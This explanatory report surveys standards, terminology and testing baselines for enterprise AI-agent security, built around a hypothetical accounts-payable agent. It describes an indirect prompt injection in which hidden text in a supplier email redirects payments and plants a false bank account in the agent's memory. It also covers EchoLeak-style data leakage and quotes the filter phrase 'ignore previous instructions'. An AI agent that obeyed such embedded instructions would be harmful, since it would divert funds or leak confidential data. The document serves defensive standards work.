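# Standard Terms and Testing Baselines for the Security of AI Agents in Enterprises

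## What is an enterprise AI agent, and what can a standard fix about its security?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, on behalf of a user or another system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, search internal databases and process invoices. To do this work, agents need access to email accounts, files and sometimes money. Government agencies, standards bodies and industry groups have begun writing common definitions, security requirements and test methods for these systems, but many of their documents were still drafts in December 2026.

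Definitions of an AI agent vary in wording, but most depend on whether the system can act. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for evidence on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excludes ordinary chatbots and assistants that look up documents before answering but do not act on their own.

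### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical manufacturer's finance department uses an agent to handle payments to suppliers. The agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up the matching invoices in the accounting system and schedules the payments.

The central component of an agent is the model, here a large language model (LLM), which by itself can only take in and produce text. The agent host is the application or platform in which the agent runs. It collects the text the model needs, passes it on, and carries out the actions specified in the model's answer. It does so through tools, which are anything the agent can invoke, such as a mailbox search, a query to the invoice database, or a function that schedules a payment for a given amount, date and bank account. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol for connecting AI applications to tools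 and data. Memory holds what the agent keeps from one task to the next, such as a note that a certain supplier always splits its invoices in two.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives a similar list: the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The centre issued this guidance jointly with five other agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May. For security purposes, the list also has to include credentials, because the passwords, keys or access tokens that an agent uses to log in to the mailbox, the database and the bank determine what it can do there.

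An LLM that only answers questions does harm mainly when somebody believes a bad answer. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of attacks and defences (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), calls such deployments passive. If the manufacturer used the model only to summarise suppliers' emails, a false summary would go to a clerk, who might well notice the error. In the accounts-payable agent, the same model's answer triggers a payment, possibly before anyone has read it. The possible loss is greater because the agent has different tools and credentials.

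### Prompt injection and the supplier's email

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the invoices due this week. One supplier's email contains a line of white text on a white background, which a person would not see. It states that the supplier has changed banks and that payment for this invoice and all later ones should go to a new account.

The host now combines the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the email, including its hidden line, into one stretch of text for the model. If the model treats the hidden line as an instruction, it requests a payment to the new account. The host then logs in with the agent's own valid credentials and schedules the payment. Nobody has stolen a password from the manufacturer or broken into one of its servers. If the agent also stores the new account number in its memory, next month's payment will go to that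 account without a second email. This is a form of what Chhabra and colleagues call memory poisoning.

Prompt injection is the manipulation of an agent through instructions placed in text it processes. The supplier's email is an *indirect* prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in content that the agent retrieves. In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker addresses the agent through its normal input. For example, an employee might type a false claim that the finance director has waived the approval rule and that a payment must go out today. Sources differ on how to separate the two. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish them by who the attacker is, which is the user in the direct case and whoever supplies the outside content in the indirect one. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body for testers and makers of security products, distinguishes them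 by the channel the instruction comes through in its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (version 0.1 draft, 18 June 2026). It therefore counts an attack as direct when an honest user is tricked into submitting the attacker's text. If a clerk pasted the supplier's email into the chat window, the attack would be direct under AMTSO's definition.

Indirect injection is the more troublesome form for most enterprises, because anyone who can write to the accounts mailbox can attempt it. NIST uses the term *agent hijacking* for an indirect injection that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an article from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards and testing, distinguishes the *user task*, which the agent was legitimately given, from the *injection task*, which the attacker wants done. Here the user task is to pay the week's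 invoices, and the injection task is to pay the wrong account.

Attacks by email have already reached commercial products. Chhabra and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot from mid-2025 that meant an email with a specially written prompt could make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for such attacks against agents.

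David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for SQL injection. SQL injection is an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Developers can cure it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never executes the data. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Filters that look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" do not help much, because an attacker can reword the phrase endlessly.

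David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges. Designers should then assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the tools directly. David C also passes on the rule that while an LLM processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier has no right to schedule payments from the manufacturer's account, so the accounts-payable agent should not have that right while reading a supplier's email. But the manufacturer acquired the agent both to read those emails and to pay the invoices. To follow the rule, the company would have to split the work between two systems, or put a person or a fixed check between the reading and the paying.

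In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Some adversarial prompt would therefore still get past a standard that consisted of a fixed list of guardrails. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. A payment system can limit the damage by accepting only bank accounts that the finance department has verified, so that a model that follows the hidden line still cannot pay the new account.

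### Four kinds of document

A written standard can still settle a fair amount about this agent, but what it can settle depends on the kind of document it is. People often use the word "standard" for four quite different kinds.

A *terminology* defines words and sorts attacks into types. The most recent one is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors, which NIST released as an initial public draft on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately, so other documents can refer to an exact entry. (Since an order of 29 September 2026, US federal documents use "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) The manufacturer, the firm that sold it the agent and the outside auditor can use such a text to record the supplier's email under the same name and compare their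 cases, though doing so will not stop the payment.

Definitions still affect which incidents an organisation counts. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent compromises its operator's rules or safeguards through significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. An unauthorised payment that the agent makes unprompted can qualify, but the same payment made after a prompt injection does not, because the injected text counts as an instruction under the document's definition. A company that reported only control incidents would therefore leave payments caused by prompt injection out of its figures.

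A *control catalogue* lists safeguards that a security programme can choose from. A control may be technical or organisational, as long as somebody can check that it is in place. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, covers information systems in general. For agents, NIST groups controls into those on the model, those on the system around it, and human oversight. In accounts payable, these might be training that makes the model less likely to follow instructions in an email, a payment tool that rejects unknown accounts, and a clerk's approval before a large payment. A catalogue can establish that the company should have an approval step, but it is unlikely to specify whether approval starts at 500 dollars or at 50,000, or whether the agent should handle changes of bank details at all. Under the October practices, for instance, organisations should limit an agent's access to what its intended tasks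 require, but they decide on those tasks themselves.

A *test method* for checking whether the safeguards work specifies how to stage an attack, what to record and what counts as success. A tester who followed AMTSO's draft would feed hostile supplier emails to a realistic copy of the agent, with invented invoices and a destination account under the tester's control, and would check whether the payment went there. This would give direct evidence about one configuration and one set of emails. AMTSO warns that results may not transfer to another model or even to a new release of the same one, and that repeated runs may differ. A test method also does not set how many diverted payments in a thousand a company should tolerate.

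Finally, *conformity assessment* means checking, by the organisation itself or by an outside body, whether the organisation or its product meets a standard's requirements. A conformity assessment scheme specifies who may do this, against which text and on what evidence. It is most useful to people who cannot inspect the agent themselves. A customer or insurer of the manufacturer could learn from a certificate that an outsider has seen the approval rule and the records of clerks applying it. Unless the scheme includes attack tests, the certificate is little evidence of how the model will handle a hostile email. AMTSO excludes general compliance audits from its draft and holds that regulatory compliance should not replace testing the actual protection. Testers and security vendors have a commercial interest in that position, but it seems right for this agent, since a manufacturer can have a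 written approval rule while its clerks approve every request without checking it.

### Three senses of "baseline"

The word "baseline" appears in all these kinds of documents and can mean a set of safeguards, a set of tests, or a single run of a test.

| Term | Meaning | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Control baseline | A minimum set of controls chosen for a class of systems | Every agent that can move money must have an approval step and a log of its payments |
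| Testing baseline | An agreed minimum of tests, conditions and reporting rules that makes results comparable | Every such agent faces the same range of hostile emails, and all testers report the outcomes in the same way |
| Baseline run | A test run without the protection under test, which shows whether the attack works at all | The tester switches the security product off and sends the email; if the agent still pays the right account, the email is no use for judging the product |

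ETSI, a European standards body, uses "baseline" in the first sense in the title of its TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. AMTSO's draft has a section on "baseline validation", which refers to the baseline run. The draft also suggests keeping tests of memory attacks as a supplement until its working group agrees on "a common baseline", meaning a testing baseline. It also mentions "learned" baselines, which are what a security product has learned to treat as an agent's normal behaviour. CAISI uses "baseline attacks" to mean the stock attacks in an existing test suite, against which it compared new ones.

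These differences matter when a company buys an agent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its accounts-payable agent "meets the baseline" because it has an approval step and a log, even if nobody has tested it with a hostile email. Another vendor could use the same words for an agent that withstood a set of stock attacks but has no approval step.

### Voluntary and binding standards

None of these documents by itself binds a private company. Much of what governments have published on agents is voluntary guidance, which an agency can write quickly and revise at will. The word "voluntary" appears in the first sentence of the October practices. TechInformed reported that the joint guidance of May 2026 advises organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A manufacturer whose first agent schedules payments is disregarding that advice, but the guidance itself imposes no penalty.

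Committees of companies, public bodies and other interested parties write consensus standards together, usually over several rounds of comments. This takes longer but tends to give the standard more weight with buyers and courts. Adoption is still voluntary by default, whereas a legal requirement is imposed by a legislature or regulator that can punish a breach.

A voluntary document can become binding without a change to its text. US federal agencies must apply the controls in SP 800-53 to their own information systems, while a private manufacturer may ignore them. Contracts have a similar effect. If a large customer requires its suppliers to hold a particular certificate, the manufacturer must obtain it or lose the business, even if its own country's law doesn't require it.

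## Who is writing the standards, and how far has each got?

Before writing one of these documents into a contract, a customer needs to know who approved it and whether it may still change. In December 2026, the documents relevant to agent security ranged from published international standards to projects with little more than a title and a two-sentence scope.

### From request for comments to final standard

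A government agency such as NIST controls its own text throughout. It may begin with a request for information, in which it asks the public questions before drafting starts, or with a concept paper describing a possible project. Staff then write an initial public draft, open it for comment for some weeks, revise it and publish a final version, sometimes after a second draft. Anyone can comment, but nobody outside the agency has a vote. Outsiders can also help write a text, as they did with NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks. Hamin and one co-author work at NIST, and the other three come from Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, an AI company. A final version of the taxonomy is unlikely before 2027.

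ISO and IEC, the two big international standards organisations, work by national vote, with one vote per country. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee for AI called SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. One of these bodies proposes a project, the members vote on whether to take it up, and a working group of experts writes the text. After rounds of comments, the draft goes to a formal ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process commonly takes about three years.

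IEEE, the engineers' professional association, starts a standard with a project authorisation request (PAR), which fixes its title and scope. A committee called NesCom recommends whether the standards board should approve the request. A working group then has about four years to write a draft and pass it in a ballot, in which at least 75% of voters must respond and 75% of those must approve. The "P" in a number such as P3709 marks a project, which can end without producing a standard. In October 2025, IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025) included the withdrawal of P3172, a planned guide to replacing encryption that quantum computers could break.

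Industry groups make their own rules and can publish within months. Anyone can read AMTSO's version 0.1 and test against it today, though its working group may rewrite it. An active IEEE project may have no text available to outsiders.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI (now CAISSI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on 17 February 2026. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies are partners. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives mainly commercial reasons for the initiative. It argues that agents are useful only if they can reach outside systems and a company's internal data, and that companies will hold back if they do not trust agents or cannot connect them. It also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim.

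The Initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out in more detail:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. It also works to keep the US in a leading position on agents in international standards bodies.
- **Community-led protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles to protocols that let agents from different makers work together. The NSF pays for work on the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
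- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove who they are, and develops security evaluations that are meant, among other things, to help customers compare products.

Under this plan, NIST supplies guidelines and measurements, and industry does most of the standard-setting. Vendors are more likely to adopt a standard they helped write, but they can also delay or weaken it. The launch announcement set no deadline for a standard.

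NIST published its request for information on agent security on 8 January, some weeks before the Initiative, which then adopted it as one of its first sources of advice. NIST asked about threats to agents, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, ways to limit and monitor the places where it acts, and what government and researchers should do next. It concentrated on risks that come from the model, including hostile data, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and a model that does harm although nobody has tampered with it. It set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login mechanisms. NIST marked nine questions as priorities for respondents short of time, none of them about what government and researchers should do next.

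By the 9 March deadline, more than 930 organisations and individuals had replied, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. They included the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and two technology trade groups, BSA and TechNet. Large companies were therefore well represented, both as sellers and as buyers of agents.

NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to give guidance on implementation, help organisations share information, and promote standards. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common concrete requests,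 including a control overlay for agents (a control baseline adapted to them), an identity and narrowly limited credentials for each agent, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and standardised evaluation.

NIST's later publications meet these requests only in part, with the most visible follow-up on identity. In February its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds worked examples with companies, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, as Biometric Update reported in *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*. Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April. A series of blog posts followed, which can show where the agency is heading but can't serve as a standard for auditing a company. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), appeared on 27 August and argues for a strong identity foundation.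 The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

NIST held a workshop on incident management on 14 May with more than 400 participants and published its findings on 2 November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61, the agency's guide to incident response, as future work. The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October are further along, at version 1.0. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

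The draft taxonomy of attacks continues a NIST series that predates the Initiative, so it can't be credited entirely to the Initiative. On 24 November the centre released another draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using AI, and measuring it is different from testing whether an attacker can hijack a company's agent.

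None of these publications is a finished set of controls or tests for an enterprise's agents. A separate NIST project is adapting the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI systems, including agents.

### International and European bodies

SC 42 is the centre of JTC 1's work on AI and, according to ISO, also advises other committees that develop AI applications. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. A secretariat organises the work but has no extra vote. Some national bodies are government agencies and others, like ANSI, are private. Companies employ many of the experts who draft the texts. The committee's authority comes from broad agreement on its texts and from trade law, because World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international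 standards.

SC 42's best-known finished text, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI of any kind. ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed in April 2026, is closer to agent testing. It covers benchmarking and red teaming (staged attacks by testers) for generative AI. Indiplomacy (2026), a news site, reported that SC 42 would discuss the proposal at a meeting in Singapore with more than 250 experts from over 35 countries. At the usual pace, it would become a standard around 2029. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), was still looking for topics for future work and planned to survey its members from 29 June to 21 August.

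IEEE has several projects on agents. The broadest is P3709, approved on 10 September 2025. The public scope in IEEE SA's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists a technical framework, commercial use and "specific technical requirements", but it does not specify any requirements or mention security. P3777, which the board approved on 10 December 2025, has a much clearer purpose. IEEE SA's *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents* would define metrics, test protocols and reporting rules so that results from different agents are comparable, with pass-or-fail measures wherever possible. It would cover robustness, among other qualities, but its scope does not name resistance to attack, so it probably won't measure how often an agent follows malicious instructions in an email.

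Two smaller projects are more closely related to security. P3763 deals with trusted identities and credentials for agents that work together, which IEEE SA calls a "Know Your Agent" service. P3931, approved in March 2026, covers the registries in which agents are described and found, including ways to detect false or malicious descriptions. It excludes identity frameworks and trust scores, so an enterprise would need both standards, or something else, to know which agent it is dealing with. Interested engineers and companies develop IEEE standards, and IEEE's balloting rules limit the share that any one interest can hold. A published IEEE standard has therefore passed a balanced vote, while a PAR shows only that the board thought the topic worth a project.

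ETSI is further ahead. It published its baseline requirements for AI, TS 104 223, in April 2025, building on a code of practice from the UK government. A European Standard based on the same work, EN 304 223, followed around the turn of 2026. Most of ETSI's members are companies, but a European Standard also needs the votes of national standards bodies. The EU recognises ETSI as one of its three official standards organisations, so the European Commission can ask it for standards to support EU law. ETSI's requirements cover AI models and systems in general, so a company still has to work out how they apply to, for example, an agent that pays invoices.

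### Industry and volunteer groups

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common web application flaws, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. It relies on volunteers, many of whom work for security vendors. OWASP cannot require anyone to follow its lists, but security teams already know them, and some of the replies to NIST cited them alongside NIST's own frameworks.

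The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), whose members include cloud providers, security vendors and their customers, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix covers AI in general. The CSA has also taken on AARM, a specification for security systems that check an agent's actions as it runs. One of AARM's co-leads argues in the newsletter Resilient Cyber that AARM is valuable because an outsider can check its requirements objectively, whereas other guidance only describes risks. That would make AARM more useful to a buyer than another list of threats, though the co-lead is not a neutral source.

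CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an alliance of AI developers and security companies. Its members build many of the products its advice covers, so they know what is practical, but they have little reason to ask for anything they can't already deliver. AMTSO has a similar problem, since its members include vendors whose products are tested. It also includes testers, which helps because a vendor that wants an easy test has to persuade people whose business depends on credible results.

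### China

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers AI in general, in September 2025. MIIT/TC1, the AI committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has started a standard on general security requirements for agents, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has built a testbed to go with such standards. Its tests cover protocols, benchmarks, cooperation between agents, and security.

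The state has more direct influence here than in the other programmes. Many Chinese national standards are formally voluntary, but a regulator can make one binding by citing it in a rule, and the ministry behind MIIT/TC1 is a regulator. Vendors therefore have good reason to follow its drafts early. Foreign companies may first encounter these requirements as a condition of selling in China, unless the two sides agree on a common text in an international body. One candidate is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that is already working on agents through F.748.46, which covers their general capabilities and how to evaluate them.

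### Status in December 2026

The IEEE entries give the status on the projects' pages in May 2026, and the MIIT/TC1 entry dates from 2025.

| Body | Document | Kind | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | SP 2400-102e2026, attacks and mitigations | Terminology | Initial public draft, 9 November 2026 |
| NIST | Agent identity and authorisation | Concept paper | Comments closed 2 April 2026 |
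| NIST, NSA and CISA | Incident readiness and response | Voluntary practices | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Management requirements | Final, December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Test method | Proposal, April 2026 |
| IEEE | P3709, agent requirements | Technical requirements | Active project, approved 10 September 2025 |
| IEEE | P3777, agent benchmarks | Test method | Active project, approved 10 December 2025 |
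| ETSI | TS 104 223 | Control baseline | Final, April 2025 |
| OWASP | *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | List of risks | Final, December 2025 |
| CSA | AI Controls Matrix | Control catalogue | Final, July 2025 |
| CoSAI | *Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems* | Design principles | Final, July 2025 |
| AMTSO | *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* | Test method | Version 0.1 draft, 18 June 2026 |
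| TC260 | *AI Safety Governance Framework* 2.0 | Guidance | Final, September 2025 |
| MIIT/TC1 | General security requirements for agents | Security requirements | Project under way, 2025 |

Most of the finished texts in the table cover AI in general, and most of the texts written for agents are still drafts or projects. The October practices, OWASP's list and CoSAI's principles are finished and written for agents, but none is a standard that an auditor could use to certify an accounts-payable agent. A customer that wants this winter's contracts to include a test method written for agents will probably have to cite a draft. It should give the draft's version number and date, because the rules for counting attacks may change in the next version.

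## Do the standards use the same words for the same things?

The documents on agent security largely agree on what prompt injection is, but they disagree about which systems are agents, how to distinguish direct from indirect injection, and what counts as "poisoning". Since the end of September 2026, US federal documents have also had a new name for AI itself. A contract can cite the right version of the right draft and still fail if the vendor and the customer understand its terms differently.

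### How NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks

NIST wrote its taxonomy of attacks to give other standards a common language. Hamin and five co-authors published the latest final edition, AI 100-2e2025, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the system's learning method, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The supplier's email with the hidden change of bank details can serve as a test case.

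The manufacturer's agent runs on generative AI, which produces text, rather than predictive AI, which sorts things into categories or forecasts values. The taxonomy treats the two separately, and within each, how the model learns also matters. For example, tampering with a model's parameters is most common in federated learning, where many participants train one model together and any of them may submit a corrupted update.

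The stage is either training or deployment. The email arrives during deployment, when the model is already in use. The attack does not change the model, so the attacker has put nothing in it that retraining could remove.

An attacker targeting generative AI may seek an availability breakdown, an integrity violation, a privacy compromise or misuse. Diverting the payment is an integrity violation, because the agent's output serves the attacker's objective instead of the company's. The same hidden line would cause a privacy compromise if it made the agent forward the supplier list to a stranger, or an availability breakdown if it made the agent stop paying anyone. Misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used.

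Capabilities are the parts of the system that the attacker can reach, such as the training data, the model's parameters or the source code. The person who wrote the email controls none of these and has only what Hamin and colleagues call *resource control*, which is control of some outside material that the model takes in while it works. The sender need not know which model the manufacturer uses, so this is a black-box attack. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole system, and grey-box attacks fall in between.

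The taxonomy leaves out attacks that resemble ordinary cyberattacks, including those on the platform where the AI runs. If a thief stole the agent's access token and scheduled the payment directly, the company would need an older taxonomy to describe the theft. A full list of what can go wrong in accounts payable therefore uses two vocabularies, which don't always match. Security staff normally call keeping secrets *confidentiality*, but Hamin and colleagues call it *privacy*, following researchers who study attacks on machine learning. A leaked price list with no personal data is thus a "privacy compromise" in the taxonomy, though it might not concern a company's privacy officer. NIST's own project on control overlays uses "confidentiality".

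Each type of attack in the 2025 edition has a code. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 and an integrity violation is NISTAML.02. A record of the supplier's email needs both codes, because the index lists NISTAML.015 under availability, integrity and privacy, so that code alone does not show whether the email diverted a payment or leaked a file. In slides from 2025, Vassilev, the edition's lead author, presented the index as a way to cite particular attacks and mitigations and to help companies build products that check compliance, which need codes that do not change.

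### What the draft of November 2026 adds

Hamin and four co-authors keep the same scheme in SP 2400-102e2026, the initial public draft of 9 November 2026, but focus more on agents. According to NIST, the draft adds an index of attacks on agents alongside the general one. In the 2025 edition, the section on agent security took up less than a page, and the index had no entry specific to agents.

The older edition already covered some of the same topics under general headings. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) says that edition named, for example, the poisoning of document stores that a model searches and "prompt worms" that spread from one agent to another. Anyone who finds no suitable entry in the new index for an attack on their agents has until 18 December 2026 to tell NIST.

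Codes and definitions have changed between editions and could change again. When NIST released an earlier edition in January 2024, the software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog that it wrongly treated jailbreaking, a user's attempt to get round the restrictions on a model's answers, as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 glossary resolves most of this objection by listing jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as separate kinds of "direct prompting attack". But the index of that edition still has no entry for jailbreaks, and its only entry under misuse is prompt injection. In June 2025 NIST also reported an error on the page where the index of Hamin and colleagues begins.

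A company that records incidents by code should therefore record the edition too. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) does this for another catalogue, MITRE's ATLAS, giving the version (2026.01) and the month of access. For a contract signed this winter, the 2025 codes are the safer choice, and the draft's index is better suited to trial use.

### Which systems count as agents

NIST alone has used three definitions of an agent in under two years. Its March 2025 glossary defines agents as programs that interact with their environment, receive information and take self-directed actions towards a larger goal that someone else has set. Its January 2026 request for information covered only systems that were built around a generative model and could make lasting changes outside themselves. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA dropped the condition about lasting changes. Their "SI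 agents" act autonomously towards a specified goal and typically consist of a generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives it tools.

ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms from 2022, defines an AI agent much more broadly, as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This definition reflects an older use of the word in AI research, where an agent might be a robot or a program that learns a game by trial and error. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is for applications that plan, act and make decisions across a workflow, which is close to how most companies now use the term.

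The manufacturer might own several systems that would be classified differently under these definitions. One is a heating controller that learns when the offices are occupied but contains no language model. Another is a research assistant that plans its own searches and reads the results but cannot change any records.

| Definition | Heating controller | Read-only research assistant | Accounts-payable agent |
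|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| NIST glossary, March 2025 | Arguable | Inside | Inside |
| NIST request for information, January 2026 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| OWASP list, December 2025 | Probably outside | Inside | Inside |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Probably outside | Inside | Inside |

The research assistant is the case that matters for security because, if it can open any web address, an attacker could use a hidden instruction to make it open one containing a confidential figure, which would send the figure outside the company. NIST had good reason to narrow its questions in January, but a company that used the same boundary for its inventory of agents would omit this assistant.

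AMTSO's draft has yet another boundary because it covers the "agentic security product", which protects agents but need not be an agent itself. A simple filter that screens the manufacturer's incoming email for hidden instructions could fall under AMTSO's draft but outside every definition in the table.

Some definitions also depend on how closely people supervise the system. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described agents in a comment to NIST as carrying out tasks "without continuous human oversight" (FDD, 2026). Schlenoff contrasted agents with earlier systems whose every move a human approves, in slides for a 2026 ANSI keynote. Read strictly, either description could exclude an accounts-payable agent if a clerk had to approve each payment. That would be odd, since the approval step is there because the system is an agent, and the clerk may stop paying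 attention. It is safer to define an agent by what its tools and credentials allow it to do.

Schlenoff also noted that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. A customer can avoid most of the argument by listing the systems a contract covers, along with their tools, rather than relying on the word "agent" alone.

### Where the names for injection attacks part

The sources agree more closely on prompt injection. Hamin and colleagues describe it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The supplier's email fits this description exactly.

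Chhabra and colleagues distinguish "direct" from "indirect" prompt injection by the attacker, while AMTSO distinguishes them by the channel. The 2025 glossary combines the two tests. It defines a direct attack as one that comes from the system's primary user through the ordinary input, and an indirect injection as one that comes through an outside resource rather than through user input. Neither definition quite fits if an honest clerk pastes a supplier's email containing an injection into the chat window, because the clerk is not attacking anything but the text arrived as user input. The company can still record a prompt injection, but would have to leave the subtype open.

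CAISI uses *agent hijacking* only when the agent completes the attacker's task. If the model ignores an instruction hidden in an email, that is an attempted injection but not a hijacking. OWASP's closest entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", is broader because it also covers misleading tool outputs and forged messages between agents.

These differences can change a company's figures. Suppose the manufacturer finds twenty hostile supplier emails in a year. The agent retrieved fifteen of them itself, clerks pasted in the other five, and the agent acted on three. The company has had twenty indirect injections under Chhabra and colleagues' definition, fifteen indirect and five direct injections under AMTSO's, and three hijackings under CAISI's. All of these figures are correct, and a customer comparing two suppliers could easily mistake one kind of figure for another.

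Academic taxonomies classify the same attack in still other ways. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey from November, gives each attack one main class out of eight, based on the mechanism that decided the outcome. Prompt injection and "action hijacking" share a class. *SoK* (2026), a survey from March ("systematization of knowledge"), lists attackers' goals instead. The diverted payment matches at least two of these: making the agent break policy, and using the agent's privileges for something the attacker could not do directly.

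The table applies each vocabulary to the email and to two variants of it.

| Vocabulary | Agent retrieves the email and pays the wrong account | Clerk pastes the email into the chat | Agent also stores the new account in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection, integrity violation | Prompt injection, subtype unclear | Indirect prompt injection |
| CAISI | Agent hijacking | Agent hijacking | Agent hijacking |
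| Chhabra and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Memory poisoning |
| AMTSO draft | Indirect prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Memory attack |
| OWASP list | Agent Goal Hijack | Agent Goal Hijack | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Prompt injection and action hijacking | Prompt injection and action hijacking | Memory and RAG poisoning |
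| *SoK* | Integrity subversion, privilege escalation | Integrity subversion, privilege escalation | The same, plus persistence |

The disagreement over "poisoning", in the last column, is the most likely to mislead someone in practice. The 2025 glossary defines a poisoning attack as one that interferes with a model during *training*. Under that definition, storing a false account number in the agent's memory isn't poisoning, because it involves no training. OWASP and *Agents of Chaos* do call it poisoning. The two attacks need different remedies. After poisoned training, the company may have to replace the model, whereas after a false memory is stored, it only has to find and delete that memory and identify any payments that relied on it. Anyone reporting a "poisoning" incident should therefore name what the attacker altered.

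### From AI to SI

President Trump announced the term "Super Intelligence" at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 and hoped other countries would use it in their documents too. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when the president complained about the word "artificial". After the speech, a State Department official told American diplomats to use "SI" in all their documents and positions. The executive order of 29 September extended this to the whole executive branch, "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and directed agencies not to acknowledge the older term in official settings.

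On 20 October, NIST's overlay project changed its name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST did not alter documents it had already issued. The order concerns the words agencies use from now on, and published documents also have to stay fixed so that people can cite them. If NIST retitled AI 100-2e2025, every contract and audit report that cites it would refer to a title that no longer existed.

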